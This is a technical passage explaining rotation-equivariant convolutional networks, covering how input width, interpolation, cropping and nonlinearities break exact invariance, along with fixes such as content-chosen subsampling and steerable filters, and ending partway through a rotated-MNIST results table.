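The exact network has the same accuracy in both halves of the table, as the proof requires. The approximate network loses 15.61 points on CIFAR-10, and this understates the loss on turned images because the average includes the upright ones. On the three turned versions alone, its accuracy works out at about 74%, compared with about 39% for the ordinary network, so approximate symmetry helps a great deal but is far from invariance.

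On upright photographs, however, the approximate network is sometimes better than the exact one, by 1.39 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.72 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. This is probably again because orientation is informative in such photographs. Some later designs deliberately weaken symmetry to use that information. On ImageNet there was almost no difference, although the researchers trained only one network of each kind.

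On PatchCamelyon, the exact network leads by only 0.74 points over the four turns, which is about as much as the results vary between training runs. The training patches already appear at all angles, so the approximate network can learn from them much of what its design doesn't guarantee.

Experiments on handwritten digits separate the effect of symmetry from that of image size. The network tested was the seven-layer p4 network that Cohen and Welling had designed for MNIST. Its first two convolutions reduce a width of 28 to 24, which the following 2 × 2 pooling layer divides evenly. Widths of 27 and 29 become 23 and 25, which are odd, so the pooling breaks exact rotation equivariance. If size alone explained the results, the result for 28 should fall between those for 27 and 29.

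After training on upright digits, the exactly equivariant network, with input width 28, was clearly more accurate on rotated digits than the networks with widths 27 and 29, and its results varied less from run to run. The same happened when the training digits were typically tilted by 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 or 40 degrees. On upright digits, the exact network was less accurate, averaging 97.69% over 100 runs, compared with 98.52% and 98.42% for the others. When the training set contained all rotations equally, the three networks scored almost the same, between 96.87% and 96.92%.

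Edixhoven also tested both networks on upside-down 6s and 9s. The approximate network's accuracy fell to 0% on both digits. The exact network's accuracy stayed at about 99% for the 6s and 95% for the 9s, the same as on upright digits. Handwritten 9s evidently differ enough from upside-down 6s for an invariant network to tell most of them apart.

### What the name "equivariant" covers

An equivariant network is usually named for its convolutions, which are provably equivariant. Whether the whole network is invariant also depends on its strides, filter widths and padding, and on the width of the input image. The same network with the same weights can be exactly invariant at one width but not at a width one pixel larger, so a claim of invariance is incomplete without the input size.

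High accuracy on a varied test set does not establish the claim either, as the rotated digits show. A more direct check is to pass random noise through the network in all four quarter-turn orientations and compare the outputs, which should agree to within rounding error. Noise is a stricter test than a photograph because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so shifting the windows by one pixel changes little.

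The problem affected well-known results for years. In *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Romero, Bekkers and colleagues (2020) noticed that the networks Cohen and Welling had used on CIFAR-10 were only approximately equivariant, because the networks applied odd-sized filters with a stride to maps of even width. The fault became visible when Romero and colleagues added attention, which gives some parts of an image more weight than others. In one picture, the weights around a horse's back changed as the picture rotated.

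Romero and colleagues thought that this mattered little for classification because neighbouring pixels are alike, and compared it to a form of data augmentation. Later results on upright CIFAR-10 photographs support that view, but the drop from 94.80% to 79.19% shows that it doesn't hold for rotated ones. Cohen and Welling's error rates on CIFAR-10 therefore do not come from exactly invariant networks.

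### Repairing the network

The easiest repair is to change the input width. A program that crops a 224-pixel square from a larger photograph can crop a 225-pixel square instead. This adds less than 1% to the input area, but rounding increases the difference in deeper layers, and the maps in the last stage grow from 49 positions to 64. Small images such as those in CIFAR-10 have no spare pixels around them. Adding one row and one column would put the picture off-centre, so the program has to rescale it with a rule that treats all four sides alike.

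Romero and colleagues instead replaced each problematic convolution with one of stride 1, followed by max pooling. A 2 × 2 pooling layer preserves equivariance when its input width is even, so images can keep their usual size. The stride-1 convolution computes its output at every position, so it needs about four times as many multiplications as one with stride 2.

The effect of this change on accuracy is unclear. The rebuilt All-CNN with p4m symmetry had an error of 7.61% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 7.59% that Cohen and Welling reported. The rebuilt ResNet44 had an error of 15.72%, compared with 6.46% for the original. Romero and colleagues had to choose some training settings themselves, including the number of images per training step, so the change of layers may not have caused the higher error.

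Software libraries let the user choose the width. QUVA Lab's *Practical Notes on Steerable Dense Convolution*, part of the documentation for the escnn library of equivariant layers, warns that odd-sized filters with stride 2 on an even-sized image break the symmetry under quarter turns. It recommends odd sizes for the image and for the maps inside the network. It also warns that training can exploit small equivariance errors if the data lack the symmetry, and that padding can have a similar effect. It advises adding rotated copies to the training data when a network is meant to handle continuous rotation. Edixhoven and colleagues found that padding strongly affected accuracy at unseen angles, but could not explain why.

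### Letting the image choose the grid

The right input width preserves the guarantee for rotations about the centre of the image and for reflections, but not for shifts. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example. Taking the maximum of each successive pair in the list 0, 1, 2, 3, … gives 1, 3, 5, … If the list shifts by one place to start at 1, the pairs change and the result is 2, 4, 6, …, which is not a shift of the first result.

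The p4 symmetry has a practical limit, because a turn about any point other than the image's centre is the same as a turn about the centre followed by a shift. If a technician turns a slide and puts it back slightly to one side, the network may still give a different output, even at width 225.

*Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021) solved both problems by using the image's content to choose which positions to keep. In one dimension with stride 2, the layer finds the position of the largest value, then keeps the even positions if that position is even and the odd ones if it is odd. For example, in the list 0, 3, 9, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0, with positions numbered from 0, the largest value is at position 2, so the layer keeps 0, 9, 1, 0. Moving everything one place to the right gives 0, 0, 3, 9, 4, 1, 0, 0. The 9 is now at position 3, so the layer keeps the odd positions, which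 again contain 0, 9, 1, 0. A layer that always kept the even positions would return 0, 3, 4, 0 for the shifted list.

For a stride of $c$, the rule for the starting position is

$$\Phi(f) = \Big(\arg\max_x \lVert f(x)\rVert_1\Big) \bmod c,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all channels at position $x$. The layer passes on this starting position together with the values it keeps, so the information about where things were is not lost. In a p4 network, the same method searches over positions and orientations together, and it can also reduce the number of orientations.

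The proof assumes that the largest value occurs only once. An image of a centred circle looks the same after a turn, so its largest value must occur several times. Xu and colleagues then choose among the tied values at random. The layer remains equivariant in its probabilities, but a single run may give a different result. They also smooth the maps before looking for the maximum, which makes accidental ties rarer.

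One experiment tested the method on autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The training images contained only shapes in the top left quarter, at angles below 90 degrees. The p4 autoencoder with the new layers could also reconstruct shapes in other places and orientations, but a p4 autoencoder with ordinary subsampling could not reconstruct these well.

The extra search should, in theory, add almost no computation compared with the convolutions, but even the version for shifts alone took about 30 minutes to train for 100,000 steps, against 16 minutes for an ordinary autoencoder on the same graphics card. Xu and colleagues attributed the slowdown to their own program, which processed some steps one image at a time. They left classification to future work, so their experiments do not show how the method would affect accuracy on tissue slides or photographs.

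Reducing the number of orientations by keeping "every second one" is ambiguous for a group. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (Rahman and Yeh, 2025) gives the example of the eight turns and mirror images of a square, which can be reduced to different groups of four. Leaving out the mirror images keeps the four quarter turns, while leaving out every second rotation keeps the half turn and some of the mirror images.

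Rahman and Yeh developed an algorithm that finds a suitable smaller group for a given reduction factor. In this example, it drops every second rotation and keeps some rotations and some reflections. Before discarding anything, their layer filters out detail that the smaller group cannot represent, which would otherwise cause aliasing. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy and preserved equivariance better, with smaller networks.

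## Rotating an image by 45 degrees and back

Unlike a quarter turn, a 45-degree turn requires resampling the image, and the result depends on how many steps the rotation takes. Equivariance is defined for a group action, so if the rotations of an image don't compose, there is no exact symmetry for a network to preserve.

### Filling in values between pixels

To turn an image $x$ by an angle $\theta$, a program goes through the pixels $p$ of the new image one at a time. For each one it finds the point $R_\theta^{-1}p$ of the old image that should land there and estimates the value at that point. The usual estimate is bilinear interpolation. If the point is $(i+u,\, j+v)$, where $i$ and $j$ are whole numbers and $u$ and $v$ are fractions between 0 and 1, its value is

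$$(1-u)(1-v)\,x_{i,j} + u(1-v)\,x_{i+1,j} + (1-u)v\,x_{i,j+1} + uv\,x_{i+1,j+1}.$$

The four weights add up to 1, and nearer pixels get more weight. If the formula includes a pixel outside the frame, a padding rule sets its value, and the simplest rule sets it to zero.

Take an image three pixels wide with a 1 in the top right corner and zeros everywhere else, including outside the frame. Turn it 45 degrees anticlockwise and then 45 degrees back:

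$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0.10&0.29\\0&0&0.10\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top middle pixel, at $(0, 1)$, takes its value from the point $(0.71, 0.71)$, where the corner has weight $0.71 \times 0.71 = 0.5$. No other pixel in the new image uses the corner. In the rotation back, the corner takes its value from $(0, 1.41)$, where the top middle pixel has weight 0.59, so the corner ends up with $0.59 \times 0.5 = 0.29$. Two of its neighbours end up with about 0.10 each.

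Rotating the image by 45 degrees and then by −45 fails to restore the original. Two anticlockwise rotations by 45 degrees also fail to match a single rotation by 90. The two rotations put 0.29 in the top left corner and 0.10 in each of the two pixels beside it, while the single rotation puts the full 1 in that corner. So $T_{45}T_{45} \neq T_{90}$, and resampled rotation is not a group action.

A simpler rule moves each value to the grid point nearest its rotated position, without averaging. *Rotation on the digital plane* (2021) proves that this rule usually sends some pairs of pixels to the same grid point and leaves other grid points empty, though never at multiples of 90 degrees. *Discretizations of isometries* (Guihéneuf, 2015) gives the average share of empty grid points as $(\cos\theta + \sin\theta - 1)^2$ for angles up to 90 degrees. At 45 degrees this is about 17%.

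### Blurring, cropping and padding

When a program rotates a cropped image, interpolation blurs it, the corners leave the frame, and padding adds content that was not there before.

We can separate the effects of interpolation and cropping by repeating the example on a larger canvas. After the first rotation, the pixel just above the old frame would hold another 0.34. The return rotation would use that value and give the corner 0.44. Interpolation alone therefore reduces the corner from 1 to 0.44, and cropping reduces it further to 0.29.

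The blurring is easiest to see in one dimension. Shifting a row of pixels by a fraction $h$ of a pixel and then shifting it back turns each value $x_n$ into

$$x_n + h(1-h)\,(x_{n+1} - 2x_n + x_{n-1}),$$

which pulls each value towards the average of its neighbours. Small steps don't avoid this. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (2026) expands the bilinear formula around a pixel and finds one term proportional to $h$ and another proportional to $|h|$. The first changes sign when the movement reverses, so it cancels, but the blurring term has the same sign in both directions and adds up. Splitting a movement into smaller parts can even make things worse. A shift by one whole pixel is exact, whereas two half-pixel shifts spread a single 1 over three pixels as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

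Cropping would break the composition rule even if images had no pixels. *A Framework for Joint Affine and Diffeomorphic Image Registration* (2026), which is about aligning medical images, notes that rotations don't give a valid group action when they don't map the image's domain onto itself. When a square image is rotated by 45 degrees, only about 83% of the picture stays inside the original frame, and rotating it back doesn't recover the rest.

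Padding did no harm in the example because the area outside the image really was black. If the image were instead part of a large white area, with a 1 in every pixel, a 45-degree turn with zero padding would leave 0.59 in the four corners and 1 in the other pixels. The darker corners are a sign that the image has been turned, and a network can learn to use them. Repeating the outermost pixels would keep this image white, but on a tissue slide it would add tissue that isn't there. Cutting the turned patch out of the full scan needs no padding, but the patch then contains about 17% different tissue, so the correct label may change if the tumour was in a corner.

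### Circular masks

A circular mask, which sets every pixel outside the largest circle that fits in the frame to zero, removes most of the problems at the edges. Rotating a circle about its centre leaves it unchanged, so ideally no part of the image enters or leaves the circle. Edixhoven and colleagues used such a mask when they tested their networks at all angles, because artefacts in the corners lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to the network's symmetry. They also applied the mask in training so that the test images would resemble the training images. They chose bilinear interpolation because nearest-pixel interpolation affected accuracy.

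The mask discards about 21% of the square, including anything relevant in the corners, and doesn't reduce the blurring. For example, if the 3×3 image has a single 1 in the middle of its right edge, at distance 1 from the centre, the values still add up to 1 after a 45-degree turn, so nothing has left the frame. But after the return turn that pixel holds only 0.38. Interpolation also mixes pixels along the rim of the mask with the zeros outside.

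### Why rearranging pixels cannot work for every angle

Quarter turns avoid interpolation by rearranging pixels, so one might hope for a cleverer rearrangement for other angles. For a continuous range of rotations this is impossible. An image with $n$ pixels has $n!$ rearrangements, and these form a finite group. In a finite group with $M$ members, applying any member $M$ times gives the identity. Now suppose that each angle $\theta$ had its own rearrangement $T_\theta$ and that these composed correctly. Turning by $\theta$ is the same as turning $M$ times by $\theta/M$, so

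$$T_\theta = (T_{\theta/M})^M = \text{identity}.$$

Every rotation would leave every image unchanged, including the quarter turn, which plainly does not.

This argument doesn't rule out a finite set of angles. In a three-by-three-pixel image, we could move each of the eight outer pixels one place round the ring and call that a 45-degree turn. Doing it twice gives exactly a quarter turn, so the composition rule holds. But each move sends corners to the middle of edges and bends straight lines, so it doesn't rotate what the picture shows.

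A convolutional network should also respect whole-pixel shifts, which adds a further difficulty. Turning an image by 45 degrees, shifting it one pixel to the right and turning it back shifts it diagonally by 0.71 pixels along each axis, which is not a whole-pixel shift. Diaconu and Worrall (2019) point out in *Learning to Convolve* that, for this reason, rotations finer than 90 degrees and pixel shifts together don't generally form a group on a pixel grid.

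They also point out that, once rotation involves interpolation, the proof of equivariance requires that turning both the image and the filter leave the sum of their products unchanged. Bilinear rotation does not have this property. If the image and the filter are both zero except for a 1 in the same corner pixel, the sum is 1 before the turn and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ after it.

*EquiVLA* (2026), a framework for robot-control models that take in images and instructions, divides the image into a square grid of patches and uses eight rotations. It reports that under a nearest-position rule, for the worst pairs of rotations, about 31–35% of the patches end up in different positions when the image is turned in two steps instead of one. Most of these patches are near the edge, where turning moves patches off the grid.

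### Measuring the interpolation defect

The error limits in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* rest on a number that measures the failure caused by interpolation. Let $\mathcal{I}(x, y)$ be the weight that pixel $y$ receives when we estimate the image's value at the point $x$. For a transformation $g$, the defect is

$$\Delta(g) = \sup_{x}\,\sup_{y}\,\Big|\,\mathcal{I}(gx, y) - \sum_{z}\mathcal{I}(x, z)\,\mathcal{I}(gz, y)\Big|,$$

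where $x$ ranges over all points of the plane, $y$ and $z$ range over the pixels, and sup means the least upper limit.

The formula compares two ways of getting the same value. The first term reads the original image directly at the point $gx$. The sum describes a detour. It first produces a transformed image on the grid, where each pixel $z$ gets the value at $gz$, and then interpolates that new image at $x$. For an image $f$, the two results differ by at most

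$$\Delta(g)\sum_{y}|f(y)|.$$

In the corner example on the larger canvas, direct reading gives 1 and the detour gives 0.44, so $\Delta$ is at least 0.56 for a 45-degree turn with bilinear interpolation. The definition assumes a grid without edges, so $\Delta$ measures the effect of interpolation but not of cropping.

The defect is zero for whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns, because $gz$ is then always a pixel and the first step of the detour only copies values. At other angles, a finer grid doesn't reduce $\Delta$, because $\Delta$ depends on distances measured in pixels. But a finer grid usually does reduce the error on a real picture, because neighbouring pixels become more alike.

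The bound is useful for showing when rotation is exact, but it predicts the error in a full image poorly. A 28 by 28 pixel image with an average brightness of 0.1 has a total brightness of about 78, so the bound for a 45-degree turn is at least 44. If all pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the actual difference can't exceed 1, because both readings are weighted averages of those values.

Measurements on ordinary images suggest less damage than the example of the single bright pixel. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, rotated handwritten digits and compared the raw pixels before and after, without using a network. Their score tests whether images that resembled each other before the rotation still do afterwards, and 0 means a perfect match. On a grid 29 pixels wide, the score was exactly 0 at quarter turns and 0.00013 at 45 degrees. On a grid 57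 pixels wide, both were 0 to five decimal places. But they warn that the score barely detects lost detail. Interpolation changes every image slightly but leaves the similarities between images almost intact, so a score near 0 does not show that the rotation was reversible.

In *REViT*, the error for the group of eight rotations averaged about 0.0013 in the first layer on handwritten digits and grew to about 0.019 by the last layer before the classifier, but the predicted digit stayed the same in 99.4% of cases. The paper attributes the error to interpolation of the input, which happens before the network computes anything.

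### What exact invariance would cost

Suppose that a network $f$ were exactly invariant to every resampled rotation of every image. A turned image is itself an image, so we could apply the invariance equation a second time:

$$f(T_{-\theta}T_\theta x) = f(T_\theta x) = f(x).$$

The network would have to give the original and its blurred copy the same output. By repeating the argument, we can show that it would also have to give that output to a copy rotated back and forth a thousand times.

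With bilinear interpolation, zero padding and 45-degree turns, we can work out where this ends. Each turn replaces the value at a pixel $p$ with a weighted average over the pixels around a point that is just as far from the centre as $p$. With the same weights, the squared distance of those pixels from the centre averages

$$|p|^2 + u(1-u) + v(1-v).$$

So on average, each turn draws values from slightly further from the centre. After enough turns, almost all of the weight in each value comes either from the zeros outside the frame or from a pixel exactly at the centre, which no turn changes.

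An image with an even width has no central pixel, so every such image fades to black. The outputs of a standard network change continuously with the pixel values. An exactly invariant network would therefore have to give every image the same output as a black one, which makes it useless as a classifier. With an odd width, only the central pixel survives. If its value is $c$, the three-pixel image approaches

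$$c\begin{pmatrix}0.17&0.29&0.17\\0.29&1&0.29\\0.17&0.29&0.17\end{pmatrix},$$

whatever the other eight values were. The network's output could then depend only on $c$.

Other padding rules change the details, and rounding to whole brightness levels can stop the fading early. Like bilinear interpolation, the nearest-pixel rule loses detail. Guihéneuf proved that under this rule, the share of occupied grid points tends to zero over a typical sequence of rotations. "Typical" has a technical meaning here, and the theorem doesn't cover angles chosen independently at random, but in simulations with up to 200 random rotations, the average share kept falling.

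Nobody turns a slide a thousand times, so it is reasonable to require that a network give the same answer only after one or two turns. This requirement is weaker than the guarantee for quarter turns, which holds for every image and any number of turns. A useful network can be only approximately invariant to resampled rotation, and someone has to measure or bound the error.

### Representations that rotate exactly

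The square grid causes the problem, and other ways of storing a picture avoid it. One is to record values at $N$ equally spaced angles on rings around a centre. Turning the picture by $360/N$ degrees then moves each value one place round its ring, so these turns compose exactly.

To allow every angle, we can describe each ring by waves instead of separate values. Let $c_k(r)$ be the coefficient of the wave that goes through $k$ cycles round the ring of radius $r$. Turning by $\theta$ changes it to

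$$e^{-ik\theta}c_k(r).$$

Turning the ring by $\theta$ and then by $\phi$ multiplies the coefficient of the wave with $k$ cycles by $e^{-ik\theta}e^{-ik\phi} = e^{-ik(\theta+\phi)}$, the same as a single turn by $\theta+\phi$. If the ring contains only waves up to a fixed number of cycles, a finite list of coefficients describes it completely. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* uses rings this way for the patch around each pixel. The values on the rings are still interpolated from a square grid, which introduces an error before the exact rotation of the coefficients.

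A program can also rotate the outline of an object exactly. *RotaTouille* (2025) works with contours stored as lists of points, each a complex number. Rotating a contour means multiplying every point by the same complex number, and the rotated points don't have to lie on a grid. With a photograph, however, the program first has to find the contour among the pixels.

A third option is to keep pixels but use only band-limited images, which contain no detail finer than a set limit. The samples of such an image determine its value at every point, so one can reconstruct it, rotate it and sample it again without loss. This works only if the limit is the same in every direction. A square grid can hold finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows, and a 45-degree rotation lines that detail up with the rows or columns, where the grid can't hold it. The image must also be infinite, because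 a band-limited image can't be zero everywhere outside a frame.

Astronomers use a practical version of this idea. *The Geneva Reduction and Analysis Pipeline for High-contrast Imaging of planetary Companions* (2015) rotates telescope images by three successive shears, which slide the rows or columns of the image by different amounts. It computes the shears with Fourier transforms on a frame twice the size, to preserve the faint signal of a planet. This takes much more computation than ordinary interpolation. Shears of this kind can be reversible, but the rotations built from them may still not form a group action, because two successive rotations need not equal one rotation by the total angle.

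### Turning the slide instead of the image

In a laboratory, rotation usually happens before the camera takes the picture. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) models the steps in this order, first rotating the continuous scene and then averaging it over each pixel's small square.

This avoids repeated interpolation, but the first photograph no longer determines the second. For example, one slide may be plain grey, and another may be the same except within the square of one pixel, where the left half is black and the right half is white. Both slides give the same photograph, because black and white average to grey. After a 45-degree turn, some pixels cover more of the black half than of the white half, and the photographs differ. No interpolation rule can predict this difference from the first photographs, which were identical. The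 problem disappears for quarter turns about the centre of the grid, because the turned squares line up exactly with the grid.

Blur in the lens helps by removing fine detail before the sensor samples the image. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) describes a camera as a blur followed by sampling. If the blur removes everything too fine for the grid, a program can recover the rest of the scene, transform it and simulate a new photograph. The paper develops this mainly for changes of size and states that it extends to other geometric transformations that can be composed and undone. Real photographs contain noise, and undoing the blur amplifies it wherever the camera recorded detail weakly. The usual remedy is to damp those parts, but this makes the composition rule approximate again.

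## Steerable filters for continuous rotation

Waves on a ring can be rotated exactly, but an image on a square pixel grid generally can't. Steerable filters therefore apply the wave idea to the network's filters instead of the image. A filter is steerable if its rotated versions are exact weighted sums of a few fixed basis filters, so a program can turn it to any angle without interpolation. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) derives which filters a network can use if it is to be equivariant to every rotation. E(2) is the group of all shifts, rotations and reflections of the plane.

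### Turning a filter by 30 degrees

Describe each point around the filter's centre by its distance $r$ and its angle $\varphi$. Take two filters, $R(r)\cos\varphi$ and $R(r)\sin\varphi$, where $R$ sets the weight of each ring. Turning the first one anticlockwise by $\theta$ replaces $\varphi$ with $\varphi-\theta$, and

$$\cos(\varphi-\theta) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi + \sin\theta\sin\varphi.$$

The turned filter is therefore $\cos\theta$ times the first filter plus $\sin\theta$ times the second. On a grid three pixels wide, with $R=1$ at distance 1 and $R=0.5$ at the corners, a turn of 30 degrees gives

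$$0.87\begin{pmatrix}-0.35&0&0.35\\-1&0&1\\-0.35&0&0.35\end{pmatrix}+0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.35&1&0.35\\0&0&0\\-0.35&-1&-0.35\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.13&0.50&0.48\\-0.87&0&0.87\\-0.48&-0.50&0.13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top right corner of the turned filter agrees with the formula. It lies at 45 degrees, where the formula gives $0.5\cos 15° = 0.48$.

The same rule applies to the filter's responses. If the two basis filters respond to an image patch with 3 and 4, we can calculate the response of the filter turned by 30 degrees as $0.87\times 3+0.5\times 4 = 4.6$, without applying the turned filter. The response is greatest at 53 degrees, where it is 5.

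If the patch itself turns by 30 degrees, then in theory the vector (3, 4) also turns by 30 degrees and becomes (0.60, 4.96). Its length is still 5, so the length is an invariant feature, and its direction gives the orientation.

Filters with finer angular detail need higher angular frequencies. Rotating $\cos k\varphi$ by $\theta$ gives $\cos k\theta\cos k\varphi+\sin k\theta\sin k\varphi$, so each frequency $k$ above zero needs two basis filters. In 2017, Worrall and colleagues built Harmonic Networks from such filters, called circular harmonics. These networks were the forerunner of the general theory.

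### Feature fields

The theory starts with a rule for how each layer's output should change when the image rotates. A feature field assigns a list of $c$ numbers to every point of the plane and comes with a rule for transforming that list. A greyscale image is a scalar field, because rotation moves each brightness value to a new place without changing it. The brightness gradient is a vector field, with an arrow at each point that rotation both moves and turns.

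In general, a rotation $g$ followed by a shift $t$ changes the field $f$ as follows:

$$f(x)\;\mapsto\;\rho(g)\,f\big(g^{-1}(x-t)\big).$$

Here $\rho(g)$ is a $c\times c$ matrix that mixes the numbers at each point. The matrices must compose as the rotations do, $\rho(gh)=\rho(g)\rho(h)$, which makes $\rho$ a representation. For a scalar field $\rho(g)=1$, and for a vector field $\rho(g)$ is the ordinary rotation matrix.

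A field of frequency $m$ holds a two-number vector that rotates by $m\theta$ when the image rotates by $\theta$. With $m=2$, the vector returns to its starting value after the image makes half a turn, which suits a line that has an orientation but no front or back. The orientation channels of a group convolution are also a feature field, with a $\rho$ that shifts each entry by one place. The designer chooses the field types in each layer, just as they would choose the number of channels in an ordinary network.

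### The kernel constraint

A convolution layer computes

$$f_{\text{out}}(x)=\int k(y)\,f_{\text{in}}(x+y)\,dy,$$

where the filter, or kernel, $k(y)$ is a matrix that converts the input list into an output list. Suppose the input turns by $g$. The layer then computes

$$\int k(y)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)\,f_{\text{in}}\big(g^{-1}x+g^{-1}y\big)\,dy=\int k(gy)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)\,f_{\text{in}}\big(g^{-1}x+y\big)\,dy.$$

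The second form replaces $y$ with $gy$, which doesn't change the integral because rotations preserve area. An equivariant layer would produce the turned output, which is

$$\rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,f_{\text{out}}(g^{-1}x)=\int \rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,k(y)\,f_{\text{in}}\big(g^{-1}x+y\big)\,dy.$$

The two results agree for every input if and only if the matrices in front of $f_{\text{in}}$ agree at every point. This is the kernel constraint:

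$$k(gx)=\rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,k(x)\,\rho_{\text{in}}(g)^{-1}.$$

The constraint on the filter is linear, so any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. A program can therefore compute a basis of solutions before training starts, and training then sets the weights. The filter satisfies the constraint whatever the weights are.

The simplest interesting case has a scalar input and an output of frequency $m$. Then $\rho_{\text{in}}=1$, and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ turns a pair of numbers by $m\theta$. The constraint says that moving round a ring by $\theta$ must turn the filter's pair of values by $m\theta$. If the pair at angle zero is $(a(r),b(r))$, all the other values on that ring follow:

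$$k(r,\varphi)=a(r)\begin{pmatrix}\cos m\varphi\\ \sin m\varphi\end{pmatrix}+b(r)\begin{pmatrix}-\sin m\varphi\\ \cos m\varphi\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $m=1$ and $b=0$, these are the two filters from the example above. The constraint fixes how the filter varies with angle but not with distance, so training only has to learn $a$ and $b$. Weiler and Cesa build $a$ and $b$ from rings with a Gaussian profile.

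The constraint can be solved for every pair of field types by breaking each type into its smallest independent parts and writing the filter as a sum of waves around each ring. Between fields of frequency $n$ and $m$, only waves with $m-n$ or $m+n$ cycles satisfy the constraint. Between two scalar fields, the constraint reduces to $k(gx)=k(x)$, so the filter must have the same value all the way round each ring and can't detect the direction of an edge. A network with only scalar fields was perfectly symmetric in theory, but it lost so much information that it misclassified 5.21% of rotated handwritten digits, compared with 2.87% for an ordinary network.

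### A finite set of angles or all of them

The group of all rotations of the plane is SO(2), and the group of $N$ equally spaced rotations is $C_N$. Applying one filter to one image patch at every angle gives a curve of response against angle. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* shows that steerable layers amount to this kind of matching at every angle. A $C_N$ network stores $N$ equally spaced samples of the curve, while an SO(2) network stores its first few Fourier coefficients.

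Rotating the image shifts the curve around the circle. The samples shift by a whole number of positions only if the angle is a multiple of $360/N$ degrees, so a $C_N$ network's guarantee covers only those angles. The wave coefficients change by a known rule at every angle, so in theory an SO(2) network's guarantee covers all rotations.

$C_N$ networks have more filters to choose from, because their filters have to satisfy the constraint at only $N$ angles. For example, between scalar fields, $C_6$ allows a six-petalled pattern, $\cos 6\varphi$, as well as plain rings. $C_N$ networks can also use any nonlinearity that acts on each number separately, since this doesn't affect the order of the samples, but each field takes up $N$ channels.

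*A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* points out that an SO(2) network effectively becomes a $C_N$ network if the number of angles sampled on each ring equals the number of waves kept.

### From the plane to the pixel grid

The derivation is exact for images and filters on a continuous plane. A program replaces the integral with a sum over pixels, and Weiler and Cesa note that the layer is then exactly equivariant only to quarter turns, half turns and reflections, as with group convolutions. A $C_8$ network is therefore exactly equivariant to 90-degree rotations if its other layers are too, but only approximately equivariant to 45-degree rotations.

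Steering the filter exactly doesn't remove this error. The same two 3 × 3 filters can be applied to photographs of stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave, with a mid-grey value of zero at the central pixel. Turning the pattern in front of the camera avoids resampling the photograph in software. With stripes eight pixels apart, the pair of responses has length 2.41 when the stripes are vertical and 2.39 when they have turned by 45 degrees, so nine pixels are enough to approximate the integral. With stripes 2.5 pixels apart, the lengths are 2.01 and 2.37, a difference of 18%, because nine pixels are too few for such a fine pattern.

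Sampling the filters also causes aliasing in angle. A 3 × 3 filter has only eight pixels around its centre, at steps of 45 degrees. At these eight angles, $\cos 7\varphi$ has the same values as $\cos\varphi$, and $\sin 7\varphi$ has the same values as $-\sin\varphi$. The program would treat the pair of responses as a feature that turns seven times as fast as the image, but the pair turns at the same speed as the image in the opposite direction.

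Weiler and Cesa prevent aliasing by discarding waves whose angular frequency is too high for the ring they lie on, with a cutoff that grows with the radius. When they used eight rotations on colour photographs, they also enlarged the filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 to reduce the errors at 45 degrees. If software rotates the image, resampling also adds the interpolation defect $\Delta(g)$.

### Nonlinearities that create new frequencies

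Even without a pixel grid, nonlinearities are a problem for an SO(2) network because they add higher frequencies to its response curves. Suppose the response curve is $\cos\alpha$, a single wave that the network can store exactly. Squaring it gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos 2\alpha$, which contains a wave with twice the frequency. Franzen and Wand (2021) show in *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs* that if a curve contains waves of up to $K$ cycles, a polynomial of degree $D$ produces waves of up to $DK$ cycles. ReLU, the common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero, produces waves of infinitely many frequencies.

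Dropping the fast waves would preserve the symmetry, because the remaining ones still turn correctly. But a program computes the remaining waves' coefficients by sampling the curve at a few angles and applying the nonlinearity to each sample. If there are too few samples, fast waves look like slow ones and corrupt the slow waves' coefficients, which breaks the symmetry.

The average of the curve shows the effect, since it should stay the same when the image turns. Sampling $\cos\alpha$ at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and setting the negative value to zero gives 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25. If the image turns by 45 degrees, the samples become 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, with an average of 0.35. The true average over all angles is 0.318 in both cases. A $C_4$ network would store the same four samples, so its output can vary in the same way between quarter turns.

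More samples reduce the variation. With eight samples, the average ranges from 0.302 to 0.327, and with sixteen, from 0.314 to 0.320. The range shrinks to about a quarter each time the number of samples doubles, but it never reaches zero.

For polynomials, Franzen and Wand show that $2DK+1$ samples are enough to make the calculation exact. But polynomials grow without limit for large inputs, which makes training unstable, so Franzen and Wand restrict the size of the wave coefficients. Low-degree polynomials were also slightly less accurate than ReLU in their tests. With ReLU and extra samples, their networks matched the best earlier accuracy on rotated digits with less than 20% extra computation.

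An older solution changes only the length of each pair of numbers. Rotation doesn't affect the length, so this is exact at every angle, but the network can't apply a nonlinear operation to the direction. A more flexible option, the gated nonlinearity, multiplies the pair by a factor between 0 and 1, which the network computes from a separate scalar field.

### The rotated-MNIST benchmark

Weiler and Cesa compared 57 designs on handwritten digits, including the set of randomly rotated digits that Cohen and Welling used. They gave all the networks about the same number of parameters and added further random rotations during training. Each result is an average over at least six training runs.

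| Network | Rotations in the guarantee (on the plane) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 2.87% |
| $C_4$ | multiples of 90° | 1.02% |
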